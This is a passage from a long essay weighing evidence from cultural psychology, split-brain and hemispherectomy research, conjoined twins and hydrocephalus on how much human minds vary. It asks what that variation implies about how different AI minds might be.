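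These are brief examples from a popular book, and a stereotype of how frightened people behave doesn't measure what they feel. Barrett's general argument against universals is also unconvincing. She says that some people lack any given mental feature unique to humans, as newborn babies lack language, and that features nearly all humans share, such as cooperation, occur in other animals too. But a feature can be universal in humans without being unique to them, and a baby who can't speak yet has the capacity to learn. Barrett herself says that people in every culture feel pleasure, displeasure, calm and agitation.

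She and Tooby and Cosmides disagree less about biology than their slogans suggest. All three accept a shared brain plan that develops differently in different circumstances. They disagree about how specialised the innate machinery is, and about whether "human nature" should refer to that machinery or to the minds that result. If the machinery is a set of specialised mechanisms, experience mostly selects and tunes them. If it is closer to a general capacity for wiring the brain, experience can build more of the mind, and cultural differences in perception and reasoning could go deeper. The argument from recombination doesn't show which view is right, because the genes for either kind of machinery would have to be nearly universal.

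Yudkowsky ends his argument with the words "we must all be very nearly clones". The biology supports this for the basic design of the brain, though sex is the main exception and simple genetic switches may allow some others. But people's strengths, weaknesses and temperaments vary by degree in countless ways, and even clones could come to think and feel very differently if they were raised in different places.

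The likeness among people, who all come from one lineage, doesn't show that other minds are very different from ours. AI developers can redesign many parts at once, like the engineers in Tooby and Cosmides' comparison, so sexual recombination doesn't limit how far their systems may differ from us or from each other. But developers can also make systems that closely resemble people.

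## How far culture changes perception and reasoning

Cultures provide a natural experiment in how experience affects perception and reasoning, because people in different places have brains of the same basic design but very different experiences. The experiment is poorly controlled, since people are not assigned to cultures at random. Groups that live in different kinds of houses, for example, usually also differ in schooling and in how familiar they are with tests such as judging lines on a card.

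Two groups differ in default if both can use either of two methods for a task but each starts with a different one. They differ in skill if one has learned something the other could also learn, and in capacity if the other could never learn it, however long its members practised. Feynman and Tukey differed at least in default when they counted. We can't tell from the anecdote whether either could have learned the other's method.

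### The Müller-Lyer illusion

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with an arrowhead at each end looks shorter than an equally long line whose fins splay outwards. Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits tested it on nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups for *The Influence of Culture on Visual Perception* (1966). Each person looked at 12 versions with different true lengths and said which line was longer. The illusion was strong for people from Evanston, Illinois, and much weaker for many African groups. The 46 San hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari hardly seemed to see it at all.

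The researchers thought carpentry was the cause. The far corner of a room looks like a line with splayed fins, and the near edge of a building like one with arrowheads. Someone who grows up among such corners might learn to see the first line as farther away and therefore longer. Cognition and Culture's *Culture and Perception, part II* points out that this would be an indirect effect of culture, because people's buildings would change what reaches their eyes, which would change how their visual system develops.

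Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan used the Müller-Lyer illusion as a leading example in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010). They argued that psychologists draw conclusions about humanity from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. By their account, American undergraduates judged the two lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while the San were unaffected. They questioned whether we can be sure that any mental process is the same everywhere if something as basic as the apparent length of a line can vary.

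Amir and Firestone (2025) argue in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* that culture almost certainly doesn't create the Müller-Lyer illusion. Guppies see it too. Researchers rewarded the fish for swimming to the longer of two lines, then showed them equal lines with fins, and the fish chose the line with splayed fins. These guppies had grown up in a transparent tank with gravel and plants. The illusion also works with curves or dots in place of the fins, and with raised lines that blindfolded people trace with a finger. In one experiment, people judged the two lines equal by touch when one was 30% longer, and by sight when one was 28% longer.

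The most direct evidence comes from nine children in India, aged 8 to 16, with dense cataracts that seem to have been present from birth. Surgeons replaced the lens of one eye in each child. When the patch came off two days later, all nine judged the line with splayed fins to be longer in every version of the test. If they had been guessing, the chance of all nine choosing that line in any one version would have been 1 in 512. Henrich and others have objected that the sample is tiny, the measure is crude and the children may have had some sight earlier in life. There is also contrary evidence from an older case, though of only one patient, in which a man who lost his sight in infancy and regained it fifty years later was largely immune to such illusions.

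Amir and Firestone also found problems in the 1966 survey. Only two of the non-Western groups, the San and the Zulu, lived mostly in round houses, and the Zulu were slightly more susceptible than average. The Bété of Ivory Coast had rectangular houses, doors and windows but were among the least susceptible. The survey's researchers had discarded people whose answers looked confused or biased, including anyone who chose the illusion-supporting line every time. In some groups this removed more than half the sample. With everyone included, the Zulu came closer to the Western groups. One tester admitted to an impulse to correct unexpected answers.

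Other surveys contradict this one. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the jungle of southern India, saw a stronger illusion than English people did. In a 1970 South African study, rural Xhosa people were more susceptible than urban ones.

So people don't need carpentry to see the illusion, and the San result is too uncertain to show that a whole people doesn't see it. But the children only had to say which line was longer, so their answers don't show whether experience makes the illusion stronger or weaker. The survey is also too unreliable to show that every group sees the illusion equally strongly.

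### Circles and rectangles in Namibia

Newer studies report much larger differences. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* (Kroupin, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared people in Britain and the United States with people in a growing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. Its best-known image is the Coffer illusion, a pattern of black, white and grey lines. Most Western viewers see rows of sunken rectangular panels, but the lines also form circles.

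*Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of the British and American participants saw only rectangles in the illusion or saw them first. Among Himba people from traditional villages, who mostly live in round huts, 96% saw only circles or saw them first. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that, in other pictures, rural Namibians often missed things that were obvious to British and American viewers, and vice versa.

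These percentages combine people who saw one shape with people who saw both. In the separate figures given by blue News (2025), 81% of British and American participants saw only rectangles, while 48% of villagers saw only circles and fewer than 2% saw only rectangles. About half the villagers must therefore have seen both shapes, so for them the difference was in which shape they saw by default. The other villagers might have found the second shape if told to look for it, as many Western viewers do.

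The cause is also uncertain. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed and that linking the result to the shape of buildings would take more research. Villagers and city dwellers also differ in schooling and in how many printed patterns they have seen. Amir and Firestone suggest that a preference for one reading of an ambiguous picture may come from attention, not from a change in basic visual processing. They also doubt the common claim that the Himba have no words for geometric shapes, since most Himba participants in a recent study could name a rectangle.

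The strength of the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a circle looks smaller among large circles than among small ones, also varies between cultures. *Effects of Culture and the Urban Environment* describes tests of 336 people in Britain, in traditional Himba villages in Namibia, and in the town nearest those villages. British children saw a robust illusion from the age of 7 or 8, but village children saw none until 9 or 10, and the gap between the British and village groups lasted into adulthood. Children in the Namibian town saw a stronger illusion than village children did. The villagers judged size more accurately because the illusion affected them less.

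Town life might strengthen the illusion, but the comparison can't show that it does, because families who move to town may differ from those who stay. In another Himba study, villagers who had visited the town even once saw a stronger illusion than those who had never been, but further visits made no difference. If the town's appearance gradually retrained the eye, more visits would probably have strengthened the illusion further.

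### Objects and their backgrounds

The psychologist Richard Nisbett proposed a broader difference in how people think. He argued that ancient Greek thought led Westerners towards an *analytic* style and ancient Chinese thought led East Asians towards a *holistic* one. *The AHS-R*, which presents a questionnaire on holistic thinking, explains that analytic thinkers focus on an object's own features, separate from its surroundings, while holistic thinkers attend more to context and relationships.

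*Not so different after all?* describes one of the founding experiments, in which American and Japanese participants looked at scenes such as fish swimming underwater. By Nisbett's account, the Japanese participants mentioned the background about 60% more often than the Americans. They also found it harder to recognise a fish against a new background, while the change made little difference to the Americans. In a later experiment, Japanese participants noticed changes in the background of a picture faster than Americans did.

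Attempts to replicate these findings have had mixed results. *Do Easterners and Westerners Differ in Visual Cognition?* reports a much larger study of three visual tasks, with a plan the researchers registered in advance. American and Asian students showed little consistent difference in judging lengths, attending to wholes or parts, or noticing changes. However, the Asian students were living in the United States, which might have reduced a real difference.

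*US-China differences in cognition and perception across 12 tasks* (Cao, Carstensen and colleagues, 2022) reports online tests of adults in both countries. In one task, participants chose whether a cow goes better with a chicken, because both are animals, or with grass, because cows eat it. Amir and Firestone report that most of the expected differences didn't appear and that two tasks gave the opposite result. The two groups showed no strong difference on the Ebbinghaus illusion. But when they described a picture from memory, Chinese participants said more about the background and Americans said more about the main object. Michael Frank, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the differences they found tended to involve verbal description and slow, effortful reasoning.

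Culture may affect some of these habits early in life. *Cognitive diversity in context* reports differences between American and Chinese children on three of four tasks, in a sample of 240 children aged 3 to 12.

*Human Cognitive Diversity* makes two criticisms of research on sex differences that also apply to research on culture. Journals have often preferred studies that find a difference, so the published record can exaggerate differences. Researchers who look for two types of mind also tend to neglect the variety within each group. *You Eat How You Think*, a review of thinking styles and food, says that many people can use both styles but lean towards one. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (2025) describes people with more than one cultural identity, each with its own script for how to think. If one person can switch between the two styles, the styles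 don't require different kinds of brain.

### White bears and strangers' questions

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria reported a seemingly deeper difference. In 1931 and 1932 he interviewed villagers in Central Asia, some who could not read and some who had recently had a little schooling. He told them that all bears are white in the Far North, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North. Then he asked what colour the bears there were. One man replied that he had seen only a black bear and did not talk about things he had not seen. Villagers with even brief schooling usually answered that the bears were white.

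Luria concluded that schooling and new forms of work had changed how people reason. But the illiterate villagers he studied often solved similar problems about familiar things such as cotton and climate. Another interpretation is that they could draw the conclusion but declined to take a stranger's word for the premises. They also had reason to be careful, since Soviet officials were forcing farmers into collectives at the time.

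In an example the psychologist Sylvia Scribner found in Liberia, a Kpelle farmer was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer, then asked whether Mr Smith is a Kpelle man. He said that he could answer if he knew Mr Smith in person, but he didn't, so he couldn't. He was reasoning from his own premise about when someone is entitled to answer.

In 2005 Maria Dias, Antonio Roazzi and Paul Harris tested the rival explanation with Brazilian adults who had little or no schooling. They reasoned more accurately when the interviewer set the problem on a distant planet, where their own experience couldn't contradict the premises. That one sentence of instruction removed much of what had looked like an inability. School probably teaches people to accept odd premises for the sake of argument, which would make the remaining difference partly one of skill.

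### Directions and exact numbers

Speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, often describe positions on a table as "uphill" or "downhill", after the slope of the land they live on, where an English speaker would say "left" or "right". The linguist Stephen Levinson and his colleagues tested whether this also affects memory. A participant memorised a row of toy animals, turned around to face a second table and rebuilt the row. If the animals had faced both left and north, the participant now had to choose between the two, because left had become south. Dutch speakers nearly always kept the animals facing left, while most Tzeltal speakers kept them facing north.

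Peggy Li and Lila Gleitman (2002) suspected that the setting mattered more than the language. They gave a version of the task to American students. In a bare room with the blinds down, the students used left and right, but they often changed their answers when there were landmarks. When the experimenters put a toy duck pond at one end of each table, the students lined up the animals with the pond. Levinson's team replied that following a pond is different from keeping track of north, and that Dutch participants still used left and right outdoors.

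Later experiments suggest that the difference is a strong default. In 2011 Li and her colleagues found that Tzeltal speakers could solve problems that required left and right when only one answer was correct. The same year, Daniel Haun and his colleagues told Dutch children and Hai||om children from Namibia to use the other group's system, and both groups found this hard. So people can learn either system, but being told to switch may not be enough to overcome years of habit.

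The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon seem to have no words for exact numbers. When Frank and his colleagues showed Pirahã speakers ten objects and took the objects away one by one, some speakers used the word once translated as "one" for as many as six objects. Peter Gordon had reported in 2004 that Pirahã adults matched small groups of objects well but made more errors with larger ones. In 2008, Frank's team found that 14 adults could match a row of up to ten objects almost perfectly while it was in view, but made errors when the experimenter hid it.

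Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) found that people made errors even with the row in view. They suspected that the people in the 2008 study had done better because Madora had taught number words in their village, which would mean that a little training made a large difference.

Frank and his colleagues then gave similar tasks to English speakers in the United States while they repeated speech aloud, which occupied their inner voices. They made the same kinds of error as the Pirahã. The two groups apparently estimate large quantities in the same way, but the Americans can also use a learned list of words to keep track of an exact number.

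### What learning to read changes

Reading is too recent for humans to have evolved brain circuits specifically for it, so it shows how much training can change a brain. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In the readers, a patch of the left visual cortex responded strongly to written words, and the response grew with reading skill. People who had learned as adults showed most of the same changes as those who had learned as children.

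In that patch, the response to faces was slightly weaker in readers, perhaps because words had taken over some of the space. A larger study in India in 2019 found no such loss, so reading may use the visual system without damaging its existing functions.

Readers also become better at telling mirror images apart, as they must with *b* and *d*, and at picking out the separate sounds in words. When researchers asked Portuguese adults in 1979 to drop the first sound from a made-up word, those who could not read succeeded about 20% of the time, and those who had learned to read as adults succeeded about 70% of the time. But Dolan (2021), in *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy*, reports that reading made no difference to how people saw illusions of shape and colour.

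Reading can create a new illusion. Amir and Firestone describe words with some letters replaced by nonsense symbols. Readers who stand far enough away seem to see real letters in their place, and the Arabic version works only on people who know Arabic. Firestone altered "went" and "wart" in this way in the sentence "She went to the doctor for a wart on her foot". People reported seeing "west" in both places, although it made no sense. The illusion depends on years of reading, but what a reader knows about the sentence doesn't correct it.

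### Defaults, skills and capacities

| Finding | Likely kind of difference | Effect of training or new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer illusion | Strength, if there is a difference at all | Knowing that the lines are equal doesn't remove the illusion |
| Coffer illusion | Default | About half the villagers saw both shapes without training |
| Ebbinghaus illusion among the Himba | Strength | Stronger in townspeople, but nobody was trained |
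| Holistic and analytic thought | Default | Many people can use both styles |
| Luria's syllogisms | Default, partly skill | Unschooled adults do better when told to imagine another planet |
| Left and right, or north and south | Default | Adults can use the other system, but children struggle when told to |
| Exact number among the Pirahã | Skill | Number words probably help |
| Reading | Skill | Adults can learn, and their brains change |

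None of these differences has been shown to be a difference in capacity. The differences in reasoning about bears, in exact number and in reading shrink with training or a change of instructions, though the evidence on training the Pirahã is indirect. The spatial difference persists in children given simple instructions, but adults can work around it. We don't know whether training would change how the Himba see the illusions, because the researchers compared groups without training anyone.

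Hearing may be a better example of culture changing perception. Adults who grew up speaking only Japanese often can't tell an English *r* from an *l*, and training helps but usually doesn't bring them to the level of a native speaker. Yet they could have had this ability if they had heard English as infants.

### Why both sides claim the evidence

Supporters of the small-cluster view can say that culture changes what a single design produces. Adults who learn to read develop a response to words in much the same part of the brain, whatever script they learn, and the differences between groups belong to what Tooby and Cosmides call manifest psychology. Supporters of the near-human view can cite the same studies as evidence that experience shapes minds, because what people learn from affects which shape they see first and whether they can remember exactly seven nuts. Pope would expect human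 data to influence AI in a similar way.

Both readings fit because people in different cultures have different experiences but share the same basic brain plan. Comparing cultures can therefore show how strongly experience shapes human perception and reasoning, but not how minds built on a different plan would work.

To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to vary the design of the mind as well as its culture. They could train several very different kinds of AI system on material from two communities, one that uses left and right and another that uses north and south. They would then give the systems and people from both communities problems that the training material didn't cover. The results would support the near-human view if the systems' answers depended mainly on the community, and each system was about as close to its community as the people in it were to one another. If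 the answers depended mainly on the design, or the systems matched people on familiar problems but not on new ones, that would support the small-cluster view's claim that a shared design keeps human minds alike.

Answers from today's language models resemble those of some human groups more than others. But nearly all of these models use the transformer design, so comparing them with one another is a weak test of how much design matters.

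## What split brains and missing hemispheres show about the limits of human minds

Surgery, illness and rare accidents of development change the brain itself, while culture and schooling change what an ordinary brain learns. Some people live with the two halves of their brain cut apart, others have only one working half, and one pair of twins has brains joined by a strand of tissue. These cases are good places to look for a different kind of mind, if a human brain can produce one.

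### Cutting the brain in two

The brain's two halves, called hemispheres, communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres. Epileptic seizures can spread along it, so since the 1940s surgeons have cut it in some patients whom drugs did not help. They sometimes also cut smaller bundles that link the hemispheres, but left the deeper connections intact.

Patients mostly feel unchanged afterwards and behave normally around other people, so researchers need special tests to find any effect. The best-known test relies on how vision is split between the hemispheres. Whatever lies to the left of the point a person is looking at reaches the right hemisphere first, and vice versa. Each hemisphere also mainly controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech.

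The patient stares at a dot in the middle of a screen. A picture appears to the left of the dot for a fraction of a second, too briefly for the patient to look towards it, so only the right hemisphere receives it directly. The experimenter asks what the picture was, then asks the patient to point to a matching one with the left hand, and later with the right. The experimenter then repeats the test with pictures to the right of the dot.

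People with an intact corpus callosum can easily say what they see on either side. In the 1960s Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found that split-brain patients would say they had seen nothing on the left, yet point to the correct match with the left hand. Touch gives a similar result. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a patient who, with her eyes closed, can't name a comb in her left hand but runs it through her hair when asked to use it.

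de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, describe a patient called Joe who saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but had no idea why. In another test, Joe saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. With his left hand he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never the food.

Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize in 1981, concluded that each separated hemisphere had its own perceptions and memories, which would mean that the surgery had turned one mind into two.

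The operation may even add an ability. *Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1985 experiment in which people had to remember two sequences of patterns, one on each side. Split-brain patients could match either sequence to a later one, while people with intact brains could not remember both. In a 1994 experiment, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides instead of one, but other people were no faster. Sceptics point out that in some other experiments, people with intact brains have benefited from divided displays.

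### Patients who respond across the whole field

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Both could report, aloud or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in view. They also did much better than chance at recognising where it was, how it was tilted and what it was. This held when they were very confident of their answers, which the researchers took as a sign that they had consciously seen it. But they could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right.

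The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver, who controls the whole body. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and picture are out of sync. In 2023 the same group argued in *Visual integration across fixation* that automatic processes are split while conscious ones remain unified.

Some older findings also fit badly with the idea of two sealed-off hemispheres. De Haan and colleagues, who include researchers from both sides of the dispute, report that patients can judge whether two lines, one on each side, would meet if extended, and can see a dot seem to jump from one side to the other. The review suggests that earlier patients who said they had seen "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify what was there.

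Volz and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, replied that information could have passed between two separate minds in three ways. First, it could have travelled through the deeper connections. Second, a hemisphere can partly control the hand on its own side, at least for simple pointing. Third, there could have been cross-cueing, in which activity in one hemisphere causes a small movement, perhaps of the eyes or face, that the other can detect.

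A patient known as LB shows how effective cueing can be. When a number from 2 to 9 appeared on his left, he could name it, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Feynman also counted by talking to himself, but LB seems to have used counting to get information from one half of his brain to the other.

Pinto's team answered that cueing should take time, and that their patients located pictures equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues said that the patients had had years to practise cueing, and that Pinto's team hadn't reported reaction times for spoken answers. They also said that in one experiment, when one hemisphere saw a picture and the other responded, the patient could report the picture's location but not its identity, as they would expect from cueing.

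Practice could explain almost any fast response, so a better test is to record the eyes, muscles and brain during the task. In a talk listed in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Michael Miller reported that he gave newer patients a computerised version of Pinto's task while tracking their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. The source is a conference summary without figures. Miller's patients had their operations much more recently than Pinto's, so both research groups could be right about the people they tested.

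### One centimetre of fibres

Miller's patients had surgery as adults in Bielefeld, Germany. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them, whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum, with a man called BT. His surgeon had also planned a complete cut but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre of fibres uncut at the back.

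Researchers have long thought that each part of the corpus callosum carries its own kind of information, and that this part carries mainly vision. The team therefore expected BT to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands. They touched one of his fingers while he wore a blindfold and asked him to show which one, either on the same hand or on the other. They also asked him to name objects by touch.

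| Patient | Cut | Months since surgery | Touch, same hand | Touch, other hand | Objects named from left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT | All but 1 cm | 70 to 87 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Complete | 6 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Complete | 34 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Complete | 26 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

BT showed no disconnection on any test. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, although she could locate every touch on it with the same hand. When she tried to copy patterns of coloured blocks with her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and she blamed her eyesight. She copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand.

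The results for touch are striking, but some other results depend on very few trials. NR named three objects from his left hand and BT named four, so a difference of one object determined which of them counted as disconnected on that test. NR also copied the block patterns equally well with both hands. BT had at least twice as long to recover as any other patient.

In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) studied brain activity in the same group of patients. They scanned four people with complete cuts and two with partial cuts, all at rest, and compared them with 100 healthy adults, according to Petrova (2025) in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less synchronised than usual. In the two people with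 partial cuts, synchronisation looked almost normal, even though one of them, BT, had lost about 90% of the corpus callosum.

The researchers suspect that BT's brain rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres over several years. But nobody tested him soon after the operation, so he may never have had the usual symptoms. People born without a corpus callosum often don't have them either, probably because their brains find other routes as they develop.

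Synchronised activity also doesn't prove that the hemispheres are communicating, since both may be responding to the same input, as two strangers watching the same match groan at the same moments. In work presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, researchers scanned eight patients as they watched a film, to test whether shared input makes disconnected hemispheres look connected. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a study of other patients, reports that some networks still spanned both hemispheres after a complete cut, and suggests that the deeper connections keep them coordinated.

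BT shows why the choice of measure matters. His brain is physically much closer to TJ's than to an uncut one, but on these tests he behaves like someone who never had the operation. A large change to a brain can have little effect on what a person can do, and a much smaller further change might then have a large effect.

### How many minds?

These experiments show which information can influence which responses. They don't directly measure how many conscious subjects a patient has, so people who agree about the results can still disagree about the number. De Haan and colleagues conclude that the evidence can't yet settle the question.

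Anyone who thinks a split-brain patient has one mind has to explain how the patient can deny seeing a picture while pointing to its match. Pinto's group says that a single perceiver receives two streams of information that never combine. The philosopher Tim Bayne has suggested that a single stream of consciousness switches between the hemispheres, depending on which one the task engages. Tasks in which both hemispheres seem to do demanding work at once, such as remembering two sequences, are harder to explain this way.

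Volz and colleagues think the right hemisphere has its own stream of consciousness. Patients can use it to match pictures to words, remember them and act on them, without being able to say what they saw. A second mind might live in the same body for decades without making itself known, because it would have little or no speech and, since it would share its body, habits and past with the first mind, might seldom have reason to protest. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter accepts that there are two minds but argues that they make up one person, in part because neither thinks of itself as separate from the other.

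Consciousness could also be partly unified. Suppose that connections deep in the brain bring the same feeling of fear to both hemispheres while each receives a different picture. The patient might experience the fear together with each picture, but never the two pictures together. This is hard to imagine, because when we try, we imagine all three at once, but the difficulty may come from the limits of our imaginations rather than from anything about the patient.

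Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that a split-brain patient has no whole number of minds. He thought the right hemisphere's performance was too intelligent to dismiss as automatic, and the patient's everyday behaviour too well coordinated to be the work of two people. He also rejected the idea that a second mind appears only during experiments, because the experimenter changes what the patient sees, not how the brain is connected. He concluded that our ordinary way of counting minds assumes more integration than these patients have.

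Some theories of consciousness do imply a specific number of minds in a split brain. According to integrated information theory, a conscious mind exists wherever the parts of a system affect one another most strongly as a whole. Christof Koch, who supports the theory, said at the 2026 meeting that as a surgeon cuts through the corpus callosum, severing a few more fibres must at some point turn one mind into two. He sees support for this in the difference between BT and the patients with complete cuts. But that difference is in behaviour, and a single perceiver with unconnected streams of information, as Pinto proposes, could also produce it.

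De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. The patient would freely choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something, such as a particular movement, while a scanner reads the answer from each hemisphere separately. Two minds choosing at random would agree about a quarter of the time. Frequent disagreement between the hemispheres would be strong evidence for two minds. Constant agreement would be less informative, since two minds might prefer the same option or communicate through the deeper connections.

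### Living with one hemisphere

When a child has severe epilepsy in one hemisphere, surgeons sometimes remove that hemisphere or disconnect it from the rest of the brain. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and her colleagues scanned six adults in their twenties and early thirties who had had this operation between the ages of three months and eleven years. They compared these scans with those of a few other people scanned in the same laboratory and with nearly 1,500 scans from a large database.

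They examined seven networks, groups of brain regions whose activity normally rises and falls together. Within each network, the regions in the remaining hemisphere were about as closely coordinated as in other people, but coordination between networks was stronger than usual. The stronger coordination might help one hemisphere do the work of two, or it might mean the networks had become less specialised.

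These six people could hold a conversation and cope with long sessions in a scanner, so they don't represent everyone who has the operation, many of whom have learning difficulties. Patients also usually lose sight on one side and have a weak hand on the side opposite the missing hemisphere, often with little control of individual fingers. In 2022 Michael Granovetter and colleagues asked 40 people who had had the surgery as children to recognise words and faces. On average they got more than 80% right. They did worse than other people, but which hemisphere they had kept made little difference.

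The last result is surprising because words normally depend more on the left hemisphere and faces more on the right. A young child who loses the left hemisphere can usually still learn to talk, but adults do much worse. In the 1960s the psychologist Aaron Smith studied a man who had lost his left hemisphere to tumour surgery at 47. At first the man could say little beyond swear words and short phrases. He understood speech better than he produced it. Over the following months he recovered some language, but never normal speech.

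Adults can still recover well in other respects. *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected one hemisphere because of a massive stroke. All seven networks in his remaining hemisphere were more strongly connected to one another than in 20 healthy people. Kliemann's team found a similar pattern after childhood surgery, so it doesn't seem to require a young brain, and it may not be what allows a child to relearn language.

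When surgeons disconnect a hemisphere but leave it in place, it stays alive with almost no way to receive signals from the world or send any out. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* reports scans of two people in this condition. The isolated hemisphere had its usual networks, but blood flow through it was only about 37% of the normal level in one person and 76% in the other. Networks like these also persist under some kinds of anaesthesia, so their presence doesn't show that the hemisphere is conscious, and the hemisphere can't report any experience it may have.

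### Twins with joined brains

Tatiana and Krista Hogan, who grew up in British Columbia, are twins joined at the head. Most such twins have separate brains, but theirs are connected. The New York Times' *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind* describes a thin line of tissue on their scans, which their neurosurgeon called a thalamic bridge. It connects their thalami, the structures that relay most sensory information to the rest of the brain.

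Their family says that each girl can see through the other's eyes and taste what the other eats. Maclean's reports that Krista likes ketchup but Tatiana doesn't, and that Tatiana almost gags when Krista eats pickles. So even if each girl can taste the other's food, they like different things. Their mother also told the magazine that the girls used to exchange thoughts silently at will, but that after a seizure the ability seemed to come and go.

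Most of this evidence comes from relatives and journalists. The twins are always together, so each could pick up a lot from her sister's movements, voice or breathing, much as LB's cues passed from one hemisphere to the other. A researcher could test the claim about taste by giving one girl a food that her sister couldn't see, smell or hear about, then asking the sister to name it. Repeated success would show that information crosses the bridge.

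It still wouldn't show that the twins share an experience. Each might have her own experience of the same ketchup, just as two televisions can show the same programme. In *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane accepts that practical tests can't settle this directly, but argues that the twins most likely do share experiences, because the brain processes the content of experiences so locally. If one twin's brain handles a taste in one place and both girls have access to the result, there may be only one experience. Cochrane adds that sharing some experiences wouldn't give them a single unified consciousness.

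### Brains thinned by fluid

In hydrocephalus, fluid builds up in the brain's cavities and can press the surrounding tissue into a thin layer against the skull. The British paediatrician John Lorber became famous in 1980 for describing a student at Sheffield University with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber estimated from scans that the student's brain tissue was about a millimetre thick in places where it should have been several centimetres, and that it weighed 50 to 150 grams instead of about 1.5 kilograms. Other specialists doubted that anyone could judge this reliably from the scans of the time.

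A rough calculation supports their doubts. If we treat the inside of the skull as a sphere holding 1.4 litres, a one-millimetre lining of tissue has a volume of about 60 millilitres, which fits Lorber's estimate. A five-millimetre lining has about 280 millilitres, and a two-centimetre lining nearly 900. An error of a few millimetres in thickness could therefore multiply the estimate several times. Images also exaggerate the loss. With a two-centimetre lining, fluid would fill half of a slice through the middle but only about 36% of the skull's volume.

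Doctors in France described a better-documented case in 2007. A 44-year-old civil servant, married with two children, went to hospital with mild weakness in one leg, and scans showed a huge pool of fluid surrounded by a thin layer of brain. His IQ was 75, lower than that of about 95% of people. His case shows that someone with such a brain can have a job and a family, but it doesn't show that losing the tissue is harmless. We also don't know how much he had lost. Slow pressure tends to damage the long connecting fibres before the brain's outer layer, which contains many of the cells that matter for thought, and his doctors couldn't count those cells from a scan.

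### The same kind of mind by another route

People with one hemisphere talk, work and recognise faces, so a mind can be intelligent without a symmetrical brain. If the two-minds account of the split brain is right, intelligence doesn't require one unified mind per brain either. Even on the single-mind account, people with split brains can reason and plan without being able to combine everything they see.

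Split brains and missing hemispheres don't tell us much about minds with a different design. Surgery or illness removes part of a human brain or divides it, and the Hogan twins' brains joined during development. The remaining tissue still has the same kinds of cell and much of the same wiring, and these people still grow up among other people. Such cases can show how much of a human brain a human mind needs, but the resulting minds are still human. Children who lose a hemisphere, for example, still end up speaking their parents' language, however their brains manage it.

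Supporters of the small-cluster view could say that children with half a brain develop familiar minds because one brain design reliably produces one kind of mind. Supporters of the near-human view could reply that these children develop familiar minds because they learn from human lives. As with cultural differences, the evidence fits both explanations, because none of these people has a non-human brain and a human upbringing.

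The split-brain patients and the twins raise a problem for the picture of mind space, which shows each mind as one point. We can't say with confidence whether TJ should be one point or two, or whether the Hogans should be two entirely separate points. If Nagel is right, TJ has no definite number of minds. This question already arises with humans, and it could become common with software, which people can copy and merge.

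## Features fixed in every human that AI systems can vary

AI developers can change several traits that hardly vary among people, such as whether a mind can be copied. Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* gives an early systematic list. (An upload is a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular person's brain.) The list includes faster and more parallel hardware, the ability to redesign one's own mind, better ways of cooperating (such as copying oneself), and freedom from human biases. Sotala was looking for advantages that digital minds might have over people, so he had no reason to list ways they might resemble people.

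### Speed, memory and size

Signals travel at about 120 metres per second along the fastest human nerve fibres and about one metre per second along the slowest. Nerve signals are slow because charged atoms have to cross the cell's membrane at point after point along the fibre. Speeds in the same nerve differ little between healthy adults. The main nerves of the forearm usually conduct at 50 to 65 metres per second, and somewhat more slowly in old age.

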